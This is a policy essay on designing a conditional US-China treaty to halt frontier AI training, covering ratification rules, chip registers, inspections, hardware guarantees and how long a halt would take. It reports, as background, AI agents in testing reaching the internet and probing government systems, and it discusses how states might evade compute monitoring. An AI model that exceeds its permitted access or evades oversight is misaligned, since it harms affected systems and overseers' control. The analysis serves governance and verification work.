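In September 2016, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping submitted their countries' documents for joining the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou, so neither had to go first. This is probably the best precedent for how Washington and Beijing could join an AI treaty, but the American part would be harder to repeat. Obama joined without a vote in Congress on the ground that existing law was enough to carry out the agreement, whereas a halt to training would need new legislation.

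### Starting before everyone has ratified

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for it or they otherwise agree. States applied the 1974 oil-sharing agreement provisionally for its first 14 months. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed much of world trade provisionally for 47 years.

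The drawback of provisional application is that governments take on duties their parliaments have not approved. To make this acceptable, governments often promise only what their existing laws allow, which is how GATT's members kept many protectionist laws. In an AI treaty, that limit would excuse the United States from the halt itself, because American officials lack the power to order one. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can also end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, even on the day that loss of control is judged to be near.

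Provisional application would be a poor basis for the halt, because states can dispute for years what they agreed to. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia then spent a decade contesting in Dutch courts whether it had ever agreed to the arbitration. Provisional application would suit the things governments can do by themselves, such as sharing test results.

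Drafters could also require very few ratifications, but the treaty might then enter into force without the states that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications and got them in about three years, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. An AI treaty among fifty countries without a frontier developer would bind almost nobody who could cause a loss of control. It might still be useful if it stopped companies from moving to those countries to escape a halt elsewhere.

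### Laws that wait for the trigger

A legislature can pass the law needed for a halt in advance and let it take effect when the trigger is reached. Thirteen American states, for example, had passed abortion bans that would apply if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. When it did so in June 2022, some bans took effect the same day, but judges in several states suspended them within days or weeks. Passing the laws early saved legislators months of work but did not prevent lawsuits. An AI company would have far more money for lawyers than the opponents of those bans had, and a suspension of a few weeks could give it enough time to finish training the model that the law was meant to halt.

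The law would be safer from constitutional challenge if Congress did not let foreign institutes give the order directly. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as binding American law, partly because handing lawmaking to an international body would raise constitutional problems. Congress could instead require the Commerce Secretary to issue the order within, say, 48 hours of the institutes' finding. A secretary who refused would break American law as well as the treaty, although a court might need more than 48 hours to rule on the refusal.

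Companies would probably demand compensation as well, but they might not get it for a short halt. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to pay the landowners.

Such a law loses legitimacy mostly as it ages. Legislators who vote for a halt in 2027 might bind a public that has changed its mind by 2032, using definitions written for models nobody uses any more. Making the law expire every few years unless Congress renews it would answer this objection, but would leave a gap whenever a renewal failed.

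### The test ban's forty-four named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 are not among them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

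The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reasonably wanted to bind every state that might build a bomb, but requiring all 44 named states to ratify gave each of them a veto. Suppose each required state has a 90% chance of ratifying within three years, independently of the others. A treaty that needs two named states then has an 81% chance of entering into force in that time. With ten the chance is 35%, and with 44 it is about 1%. An AI treaty could instead require ratification by the United States, China and any eight of, say, fifteen other states. On the same assumptions, its chance would still be about 81%, because at least eight of the fifteen would almost certainly ratify.

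Governments influence one another's decisions, and one refusal can give several others an excuse to refuse. This makes a short list even more useful, along with a joint ceremony like the one in Hangzhou.

The test ban has been of some use even though it has not entered into force. Between 1998 and 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon, and the treaty's preparatory organisation built a worldwide network that detects explosions. But the organisation can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. An unratified AI treaty might similarly produce shared tests and a habit of restraint, but it would not give the institutes a right of entry or oblige states to halt training.

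### Forces the Security Council never received

Article 43 of the UN Charter failed in a different way, because the Charter has been in force since 1945. In this article, members promised to provide troops whenever the Security Council called for them, under special agreements that they would negotiate "as soon as possible". When the military chiefs of the five permanent members reported on the matter in April 1947, they disagreed about the size of each country's contribution, about bases, and about how soon the troops should go home afterwards. The Soviet Union wanted all five to provide identical forces, while the others preferred contributions that were comparable overall. The talks were deadlocked by the summer of 1948. No country has ever concluded such an agreement, so the Council has relied on troops that members volunteer.

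In December 1945 the United States Congress passed a law setting out how a president could negotiate an agreement under Article 43 of the UN Charter and supply troops once Congress had approved it. No such agreement was ever concluded, so the law's troop provisions were never used.

An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it left the difficult parts for later. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, favour a framework convention, in which states usually accept general duties first and settle the details in later protocols. Governments took this approach to protecting the ozone layer and agreed the Montreal Protocol only two years after the convention. But each protocol needs its own ratifications, and a government can support the convention while stalling on a protocol that would burden it. If states ratified a duty to halt but left the voting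 rule, the standard of proof and the inspectors' rights to a protocol, the duty could have no practical effect, like Article 43.

Drafters can avoid this by putting a complete set of rules in an annex that takes effect with the treaty and stays in force until the parties agree on replacements. Negotiating the annex would delay the signing, perhaps by a year or more. But a government that disliked the inspection rules would have to propose better ones, since stalling would leave the existing rules in place.

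## Preparing the means to halt while the treaty is dormant

A treaty with complete rules, backed by national laws, would still fail if nobody could find the large training runs when it was time to halt them. Suppose the institutes find that loss of control is near, and Washington and Beijing both order a halt. Each government can send officials to the data centers it knows about at home. But neither can tell whether a data center in the other country is training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether there are others it has never heard of. Each would suspect the other of continuing to train, and if the treaty let a state resume when its rival had not halted, the halt might last only a week.

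Some tools for checking compliance take days to set up and others take years. Those that take longer to set up than the warning period have to be ready in advance. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to inspect data centers on a large scale or shut them down, because subtler methods are not ready.

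### The fullest design so far

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would restrict training from the start, without waiting for an alarm, but most of its mechanisms would also suit a conditional treaty.

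The draft sets three compute thresholds:

- It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much.
- It bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models are already public, so states can't stop people using them, but they can stop large modifications.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. The developer hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.

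To make these limits checkable, states would bring every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to be exempt could hardly break the ban. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers would stay where they are, while owners of smaller covered clusters would move them into monitored buildings and use them remotely. States would have 120 days to complete these steps and file a register of their clusters, which they would update every 90 days.

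For suspicious sites that nobody has declared, the draft provides challenge inspections. The host country must give access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. As written, either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is the case that matters most. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this better: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. (Even so, no member had asked for one by 2025.)

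The draft also contains a small conditional halt. If monitoring of a permitted run reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the treaty's technical staff can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until they consider it safe to continue.

A conditional treaty could divide up the rest roughly like this:

| Part of the MIRI draft | What could run in peacetime | What could wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
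| Training limits | Advance notice of very large runs | The ban |
| Register of chips | Large and medium clusters | The smallest clusters |
| Moving chips into monitored buildings | Monitoring of large data centers where they stand | Moving small clusters |
| Oversight of chip production | Tracking new chips from factory to data center | Limits on production |
| Checks on how chips are used | Trials, then meters at the largest sites | Proof that chips are off or only running approved models |
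| Challenge inspections | A few a year | More, at shorter notice |
| Limits on AI research | Little or nothing | A ban on work that makes general-purpose models stronger |

Scher and colleagues outline a similar sequence as one possible path to their full agreement. The United States and China would first exchange confidential lists of data centers every year and warn each other of major training runs. They would then jointly test methods of checking chip use, and accept binding limits only after that.

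### A register of chips and data centers

States could start a register now, beginning with the largest sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s is hard to hide because it needs a big building, heavy power lines and a lot of cooling. Smaller clusters can be traced mostly through records. The table lists Scher and colleagues' estimates, along with a calculation of how long each cluster would take, at the same speed, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold.

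| Cluster, in H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | When states could have such clusters registered | What would help foreign inspectors find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, sometimes satellites |
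| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 | Sales records, site visits, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 | Sales records, watching the black market |

The "Day 1" entries assume that states track their clusters above 1,000 H100s before the agreement takes effect. A state that started looking for them on the day of the alarm would be much slower.

Judging by the third column, if a conditional treaty halted only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could at first ignore clusters of a hundred chips, which they would have to find under MIRI's stricter limit. A peacetime register could then be far smaller and less intrusive than MIRI's.

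A chip register would still have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. Military data centers are another gap, since few armed forces will want to list them. A register also records only the location of chips, not how they are used.

### Reports from cloud companies

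A developer without its own data center can rent one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring cloud companies to check who their largest customers are, what they want the computing power for and how they use it, much as banks check large depositors. The paper, written by a team that includes a researcher from PauseAI, aims to design a "pause button" for AI training.

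Such reports could reveal an unknown developer renting thousands of chips. They would reveal much less about a company that trains in its own data centers, and nothing about a secret government project.

The checks need a legal basis but no new technology. In January 2024 the US government used emergency production powers to collect information on frontier AI development, and that September it proposed a permanent reporting rule. Fist and colleagues note that it never finalised the rule. One of the easiest preparations has therefore already stalled in the country with the most frontier AI development to report.

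### Inspection rights

Human inspectors could start sooner than any device and see more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They would walk the floors, question employees and have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. Most AI companies already log this information, so they could give inspectors access quickly.

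Inspectors with that much access could check promises that can't be checked by metering power use. They could see whether AI systems were running research without supervision, or whether a company was training a model to hack and calling it safety work. They would look for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the computing power at the sites they could visit.

Inspections would expose a company's secrets to a rival government. AI Frontiers is partly right that spies can steal these secrets anyway, but theft is slow and incomplete, while an inspector could read everything in order and ask questions about it. Inspectors' access would also give thieves another way to reach model weights. Two governments might accept these risks after a disaster, which is the situation AI Frontiers mostly discusses, but they are unlikely to accept them years in advance over a danger that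 one of them doubts.

While the treaty is dormant, states might agree only on the right to inspect and the practical details: a list of approved inspectors, their visas and security clearances, and read-only accounts that stay locked until the treaty is triggered. A country's own officials could do more before then. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. An AI safety institute could similarly station inspectors at each large laboratory, though foreign governments would have to trust their reports.

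Arms control also provides a precedent for more limited foreign access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile plants for 13 years and weigh or sometimes x-ray vehicles that came out, but they could not enter the plants. At the gate of a data center, inspectors could count chips going in and measure power and network traffic. They could probably tell whether the site was in heavy use, but would have more trouble identifying the computation being run.

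### Devices in and around the chips

Monitoring devices could show whether a data center is training a model or running a finished one, without revealing the code to a rival. The simplest device is a power meter. Training usually draws more power than running a finished model, with sharp peaks when thousands of chips work in step. Nobody yet knows whether a determined cheat could disguise one as the other. Another method is to rerun a small random sample of the data center's declared work and check whether the results match.

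Fist and colleagues think none of these methods is mature, and report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. Equipment is also a bottleneck, because a good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, more than the American testing center's yearly budget.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare several ways of building limits into the hardware:

| Method | How it works | Development time, estimated in 2025 | Main weakness |
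|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows after a set amount of work unless it gets a new licence | Under a year, as a software update to the chip | A skilled state could tamper with it or forge licences |
| Fixed sets | Limits on how many chips can work together, or how fast they exchange data | Under a year | Developers can split training between sites |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts a model's weights, which then run only where an outside body allows | 1 to 5 years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
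| Hardware-enabled guarantees | A tamper-proof supervising processor checks everything the chip does | Several years | Nobody has built a deployable version |

Offline licensing is the best fit for a dormant treaty. Chips would work normally for years while their licences renewed automatically, and the licensing body would start a halt by no longer renewing them. It is hard to decide who should issue the licences. A government that licensed its own chips would give its rival no assurance. If both governments had to approve every licence, either could switch off the other's data centers in a trade dispute, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. Software-based licensing is also too easy to break to restrain a major power.

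Fixed sets may already be losing their value. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the data exchange previously needed and got similar results.

#### Hardware that two rivals could both trust

Hardware-enabled guarantees are more ambitious. Engineers would seal each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor. That processor could block forbidden work and prove the chip had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing anything else about its work.

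Neither China nor the United States would trust such a device if the other had designed it. Cryptographers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a joint design in which engineers from both sides justify every choice to each other. They also suggest using two supervising processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip whenever their outputs differ. In their example, this redundancy would raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%.

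Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take finished devices apart. If they test one device in a thousand at random, the chance of catching at least one of *n* doctored devices is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*.

If random testing has a 0.1% chance of catching a single doctored device, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 and an over 99% chance of catching at least one of 5,000. Random testing would therefore probably deter a state that needed thousands of doctored devices for a secret training run, but it would hardly ever stop someone who needed just one to smuggle out a finished model.

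Timing is the greatest weakness. The devices would offer little protection until most of the world's AI chips had them, and chips stay in use for a few years. If designing the devices took three years and replacing old chips took another three, work that began today would provide meaningful protection around the end of 2032.

### Rehearsals

Governments rehearse for epidemics and nuclear accidents, and they could rehearse a halt with the tools they already have. One side might choose a large data center in the other country and give its own inspectors 24 hours to determine whether the site had been training a model that week. The hosts would be allowed to deceive them. The drill would test the meters and expose ordinary problems, such as a visa that takes ten days or a night manager who refuses to let the inspectors in.

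Fist and colleagues propose test clusters that researchers may try to break into, prizes for verification methods that survive attack, and one data center built so that outsiders can check everything it does. They also want the US government to use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. They argue that the exercise of planning for a sudden jump in AI capabilities is worth more than the resulting plan. July's breach supports this argument, since the staff who handled OpenAI's first security alarm did not understand it.

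### What happens if governments wait

Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the MIRI draft, examines in *The Closing Window* how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. The paper lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and classifies them by how easily states could reverse them. Four look reversible, including companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. The other five, mostly involving knowledge or software that nobody can take back, would be almost impossible to reverse.

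The most predictable of the five is that training keeps getting more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose inspectors today need to watch every cluster of 10,000 chips or more to stop a certain kind of model. In two years, they would need to watch clusters of about 1,100 chips at the slower rate, or three chips at the faster rate, when no register could work. The range is so wide that governments can't know whether they have a decade or a year.

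A dangerous model that already exists is an even harder problem. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small external drive, and nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. States would therefore have to monitor small clusters that only run models, which is much more intrusive than watching a few hundred large sites. If the model could do AI research, it might keep making training more efficient during the halt.

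This is a serious problem for conditional treaties in general, because a trigger that depends on a finished model failing a test could go off just after the easier kind of halt is no longer enough. Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return in advance, and so wants governments to act early.

The early steps are fairly modest:

- Governments would track existing chips, and require new ones to report their location in order to work.
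- They would encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, so that the chips stay in a few large data centers.
- They would keep chip production in a few countries and pay for research on monitoring.
- Developers would have to report capabilities and incidents.
- The United States and China would tell each other where their large data centers are.

Barnett's classifications are one researcher's judgements, and MIRI has a strong view about what governments should do with the time. Some of the classifications may be too pessimistic. For instance, hidden chips wear out and become outdated, so a state that tracked all new production would gradually regain control of the total stock. But the argument about finished models doesn't depend on MIRI's outlook, and I have not found a good counterargument.

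### How dormant the treaty would really be

All this preparation undermines the main selling point of a conditional treaty, which is the low expected cost of signing. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 5% chance of a halt costing 100 units expected to lose 5 units by signing. If preparation cost even 1 unit a year, the government would spend 10 units over ten years without a halt, twice the loss it expected from a halt. The Observatory's 2024 version looks cheap largely because it leaves out these costs, many of which the 2025 version includes.

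China might have to give up even more. Barnett wants to use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep chip production concentrated. Fist and colleagues recommend, in the same report, tighter controls on chips and equipment and joint work with Beijing on verification. Beijing could see a chip register as a tool for enforcing American export controls, and a concentrated supply chain would mean giving up on an industry that China is spending heavily to build. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of monitored chips. Scher and colleagues make access to chips a benefit of membership, but they too would require American and Chinese consent before any member could buy chipmaking equipment.

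Some of these preparations would be much more burdensome than others. A register of large data centers, notice of large training runs and a yearly drill would require a few hundred officials and cause some embarrassment. Both governments might want the register anyway, to catch smugglers or plan power supplies. Security hardware would be far more expensive, since at 5% of the price of chips it would add $5 billion to every $100 billion spent on them. Putting foreign inspectors inside laboratories would cost little, but the laboratories would lose much of their secrecy.

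A treaty could therefore begin with the register, the notices and the drills, and put monitoring devices only into new chips as they became available. A lower alarm, set off by evidence well short of the finding that stops training, could bring in foreign inspectors. This would make the treaty easier to sign but would give governments one more trigger to argue about. An early alarm would work only for measures that can be put in place within days or weeks, because it is unlikely to leave enough time to design a new chip.

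If the United States and China refused even the register, each could still use satellite images and power lines to find the other's largest data centers without permission. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power on their own. A government that relied on such methods would know roughly how many large sites its rival had, but it would find it much harder to prove to anyone else that one of them was still being used for training.

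## Halting in time once the alarm is given

Even with inspectors, laws and a chip register in place, a halt takes time, and AI systems keep improving while officials work. A worrying test result must reach the institutes, and other examiners must confirm it. The institutes must then agree on a finding, governments must issue orders, and companies must stop training. Each country must then convince the others that it has stopped.

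### Six steps from first sign to proof

The fast estimates below assume that all the preparations are finished and nobody obstructs. Most of the slow ones come from real cases.

| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis of the fast estimate | Basis of the slow estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first sign reaches the institutes | 1 day | 8 weeks | Evaluators inside the company report it at once | OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in late May; the company disclosed the attack on 21 July |
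| Other examiners confirm it | 1 week | 12 weeks | A guess, for repeating tests prepared in advance | METR's study of Anthropic, August to November 2026 |
| Joint finding | 8 days | 7 weeks | The four 48-hour steps of the oil-sharing agreement | Ebola in 2014, from the June warning to the declaration |
| Government order | 2 days | 4 months | A law with a 48-hour deadline | Congress's approval of the 1972 missile agreement |
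| Companies stop | 1 day | 2 weeks | A guess, since developers can save a training run and stop it within hours | A company that uses all of a 14-day deadline |
| Proof to other states | 1 week | 4 months | Inspectors with visas and accounts ready | The 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for moving chips into monitored buildings |

Training stops after 19 days on the fast path and after nearly 11 months on the slow one. Proving that it has stopped brings the totals to 26 days and nearly 15 months. Some steps could overlap, for instance if governments drafted their orders while examiners repeated the tests.

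Confirmation is the step with the best recent evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working at the company between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that capability scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

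Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to that number. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has, based on METR's report (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). A factor of two lies well inside METR's interval, so eleven weeks of unusually good access did not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold. A bigger team would have finished sooner but might have been just as uncertain.

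Reaching a joint finding on such evidence would be even harder. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic would probably be least willing to share this evidence with a Chinese institute, which would have to vote on the same question.

An order can take effect quickly if a law already supports it and the company complies. When export controls restricted two Anthropic models in June, the company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). No comparable law covers training, which is why the slow estimate for this step is so long.

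Outsiders may also struggle to tell when a company has stopped. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, for the second time in three months. Condon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed new incidents on 25 September. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a Verge article, dates the pause from 20 September. These accounts differ by five days over a pause that the company announced itself, so a week is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to prove a halt to a suspicious rival.

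### How an emergency might unfold

Governments may not follow these steps in order. One scenario from 2026 begins with an American president becoming frightened of losing control of AI and summoning the heads of the AI companies and the top security advisers. Its author expects something like the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which about fifteen people made the main decisions over thirteen days.

In the scenario, a scramble of two to four weeks follows. The companies sign a voluntary charter on what they will not do and how they will check on each other, and the US government makes an interim deal with China. The deal strictly limits the few data centers large enough for the most dangerous training, and both sides monitor them with methods they already trust, such as satellites, spies and inspectors. This gives governments about three months, which they use to develop better verification and negotiate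 a lasting agreement.

That probably describes how frightened leaders behave better than a neat table does. But the scramble starts only once the president is convinced. If the first two steps take 20 weeks, as in the slow estimates, and the scramble takes four more, training stops about five and a half months after the first sign.

Halting in time also requires a president who wants to stop. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

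The scenario's author doubts that treaties would help much in such a crisis because they take years to put into operation. That delay is also a reason to finish one beforehand. If leaders had already agreed on a trigger, a voting rule and a list of data centers, they could spend the weeks of the crisis arguing about the evidence. The author would leave most hardware-based verification until after the interim deal, when money for it would be plentiful, but no amount of money could replace most of the world's chips in three months.

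### What a delay costs

METR measures AI progress by task length, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A delay of *t* months therefore multiplies it by

2^(*t*/3.6).

If everyone knew the task length at which models became dangerous, the alarm would have to sound at 1 divided by that number.

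| Delay before training stops | Growth in task length | Alarm must sound at | The same, if growth is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days (fast path) | 1.13-fold | 89% of the dangerous level | 79% |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 56% | 31% |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 31% | 10% |
| 10.7 months (slow path) | 7.8-fold | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 10% | 1% |

Suppose, for illustration, that loss of control became likely once models could do a month's work, about 160 hours. The best public models in METR's November update completed work of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. With a six-month process, the alarm would have to sound at about 50 hours, which models would reach around three months after the update. With the slow process, the alarm should have sounded at about 21 hours, which models have already passed.

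In one case, outside confirmation took about one doubling time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date.

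#### Why task length is only a stand-in

Nobody knows what task length would signal danger, and task length does not measure danger directly. A model capable of a month's work could be obedient, while a weaker one could escape through a poorly secured network. METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

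Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam thinks the gap is widening. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If the treaty defined danger by real work inside the companies instead of the extrapolated figures, the alarm might sound that much later.

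The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That would put the alarm for a six-month process between 28% and 35% of the dangerous level. The task lengths were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The relation between task length and difficulty is more regular above half an hour, so this affects the older part of the trend more than the forecast.

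#### Growth may not stay at this pace

In January, METR (2026) shortened its own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to about 131. For comparison, 3.6 months is about 110 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the computing budget. The slowdown had not occurred by November.

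Growth may speed up further as AI does more of the research. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, task length would grow about 3.5-fold in six months instead of 3.2-fold, and about 30-fold in twelve months instead of 10-fold. Failing to forecast this speed-up would hardly matter if a halt took six months, but would ruin the safety margin if it took twelve.

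Researchers disagree about whether the acceleration will compound like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments, but thinks a shortage could still come later and that explosive acceleration is far from inevitable.

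### What has to stop and what can continue

Training is only part of what makes AI systems more capable or more dangerous, so a treaty that halted only training could leave much of the danger in place.

| Activity | During a general halt | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the first long stage of training | Stop at the frontier | It produces stronger models |
| Reinforcement learning | Stop at the frontier | It can make an existing model much more capable with less computing power |
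| AI research by AI agents | Stop, apart from approved safety work | It makes the next training run stronger |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Stop for models under suspicion, restrict the rest | These are usually the most capable models |
| Models already on sale | Continue, unless the finding covers them | Millions of people depend on them |
| Stolen or openly published copies | Beyond the reach of any order | Nobody can recall every copy |

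The July attack came from models that were being tested. An order that stopped OpenAI's training on the first day would have left those agents running, with the same tools and internet access.

OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation and tool use by its most capable models as well as training, according to SnipVote. Cutting off tools makes sense because a model that can only produce text has far fewer ways to break into other systems. Stopping evaluations is more awkward under a treaty, since the institutes need tests to learn whether the danger is real. They could keep testing in sealed facilities, with better containment than OpenAI had in July.

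#### Research without a training run

AI agents can improve training methods without starting a large training run. In an Anthropic experiment published in April 2026, researchers gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

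Even so, inspectors who looked only for large training runs would never notice $18,000 of computing. If agents spent a one-year halt making training three times as efficient, the low end of the range Barnett cites, the first run afterwards on the same chips would achieve as much as a run three times as large before the halt. Developers would probably have bought more chips by then too, so the danger that the halt had postponed would arrive all at once.

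A ban on research by agents would be hard to define, because better methods of supervising models can also make them more useful, and an agent that fixes a bug in training software helps whatever the company trains next. It might be more practical to set limits according to the model involved. During a halt, staff could use models that were already on sale for ordinary engineering, while experiments with anything stronger would need approval from an on-site examiner. Even so, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so engineers who had to go back to an older model would work more slowly on everything, including security.

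#### Work for idle chips

Data centers could keep running during a halt. The Institute for Progress proposes that companies which cross a threshold for risky automated research should shift computing power and staff to serving customers, building new applications, and making AI research safer. This proposal falls well short of a halt, since the institute thinks AI could still improve much faster under it than today. But the same shift would work during a halt, and would make the halt less expensive because chips that serve customers keep earning money.

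It would also make cheating easier. An agent that answers a bank's questions and an agent that designs training experiments can run on the same chips in much the same way, and only someone with access to the logs could tell them apart. States that wanted to be certain no such experiments were being designed would have to switch off more agents than the danger required.

### Three ways to gain time

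A treaty can slow growth while officials deliberate, stop the suspect work before they decide, or trigger the alarm earlier. Each option brings a different kind of false alarm.

#### Slowing down at a lower alarm

Under a graded trigger, early signs bring a partial slowdown and only the full finding brings a halt. If a lower alarm halved the rate of growth at once, task length would grow 1.8-fold during a six-month process instead of 3.2-fold, so the alarm could sound at 56% of the dangerous level instead of 31%.

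Halving the rate would take a deep cut in computing power, however. In a simple model that Cotra uses, researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments count equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. A company that rationed only computing power would have to cut the amount it uses for experiments by three quarters to halve that pace. It would also have to hold back its largest training runs, which add to capability separately. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is a much milder restriction.

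A false alarm at this level does less harm than one that stops everything, and it doesn't interrupt service to customers. But false alarms would be more frequent, and companies might come to treat a permanent slowdown as normal and lobby to redefine it.

#### Pausing while the institutes check

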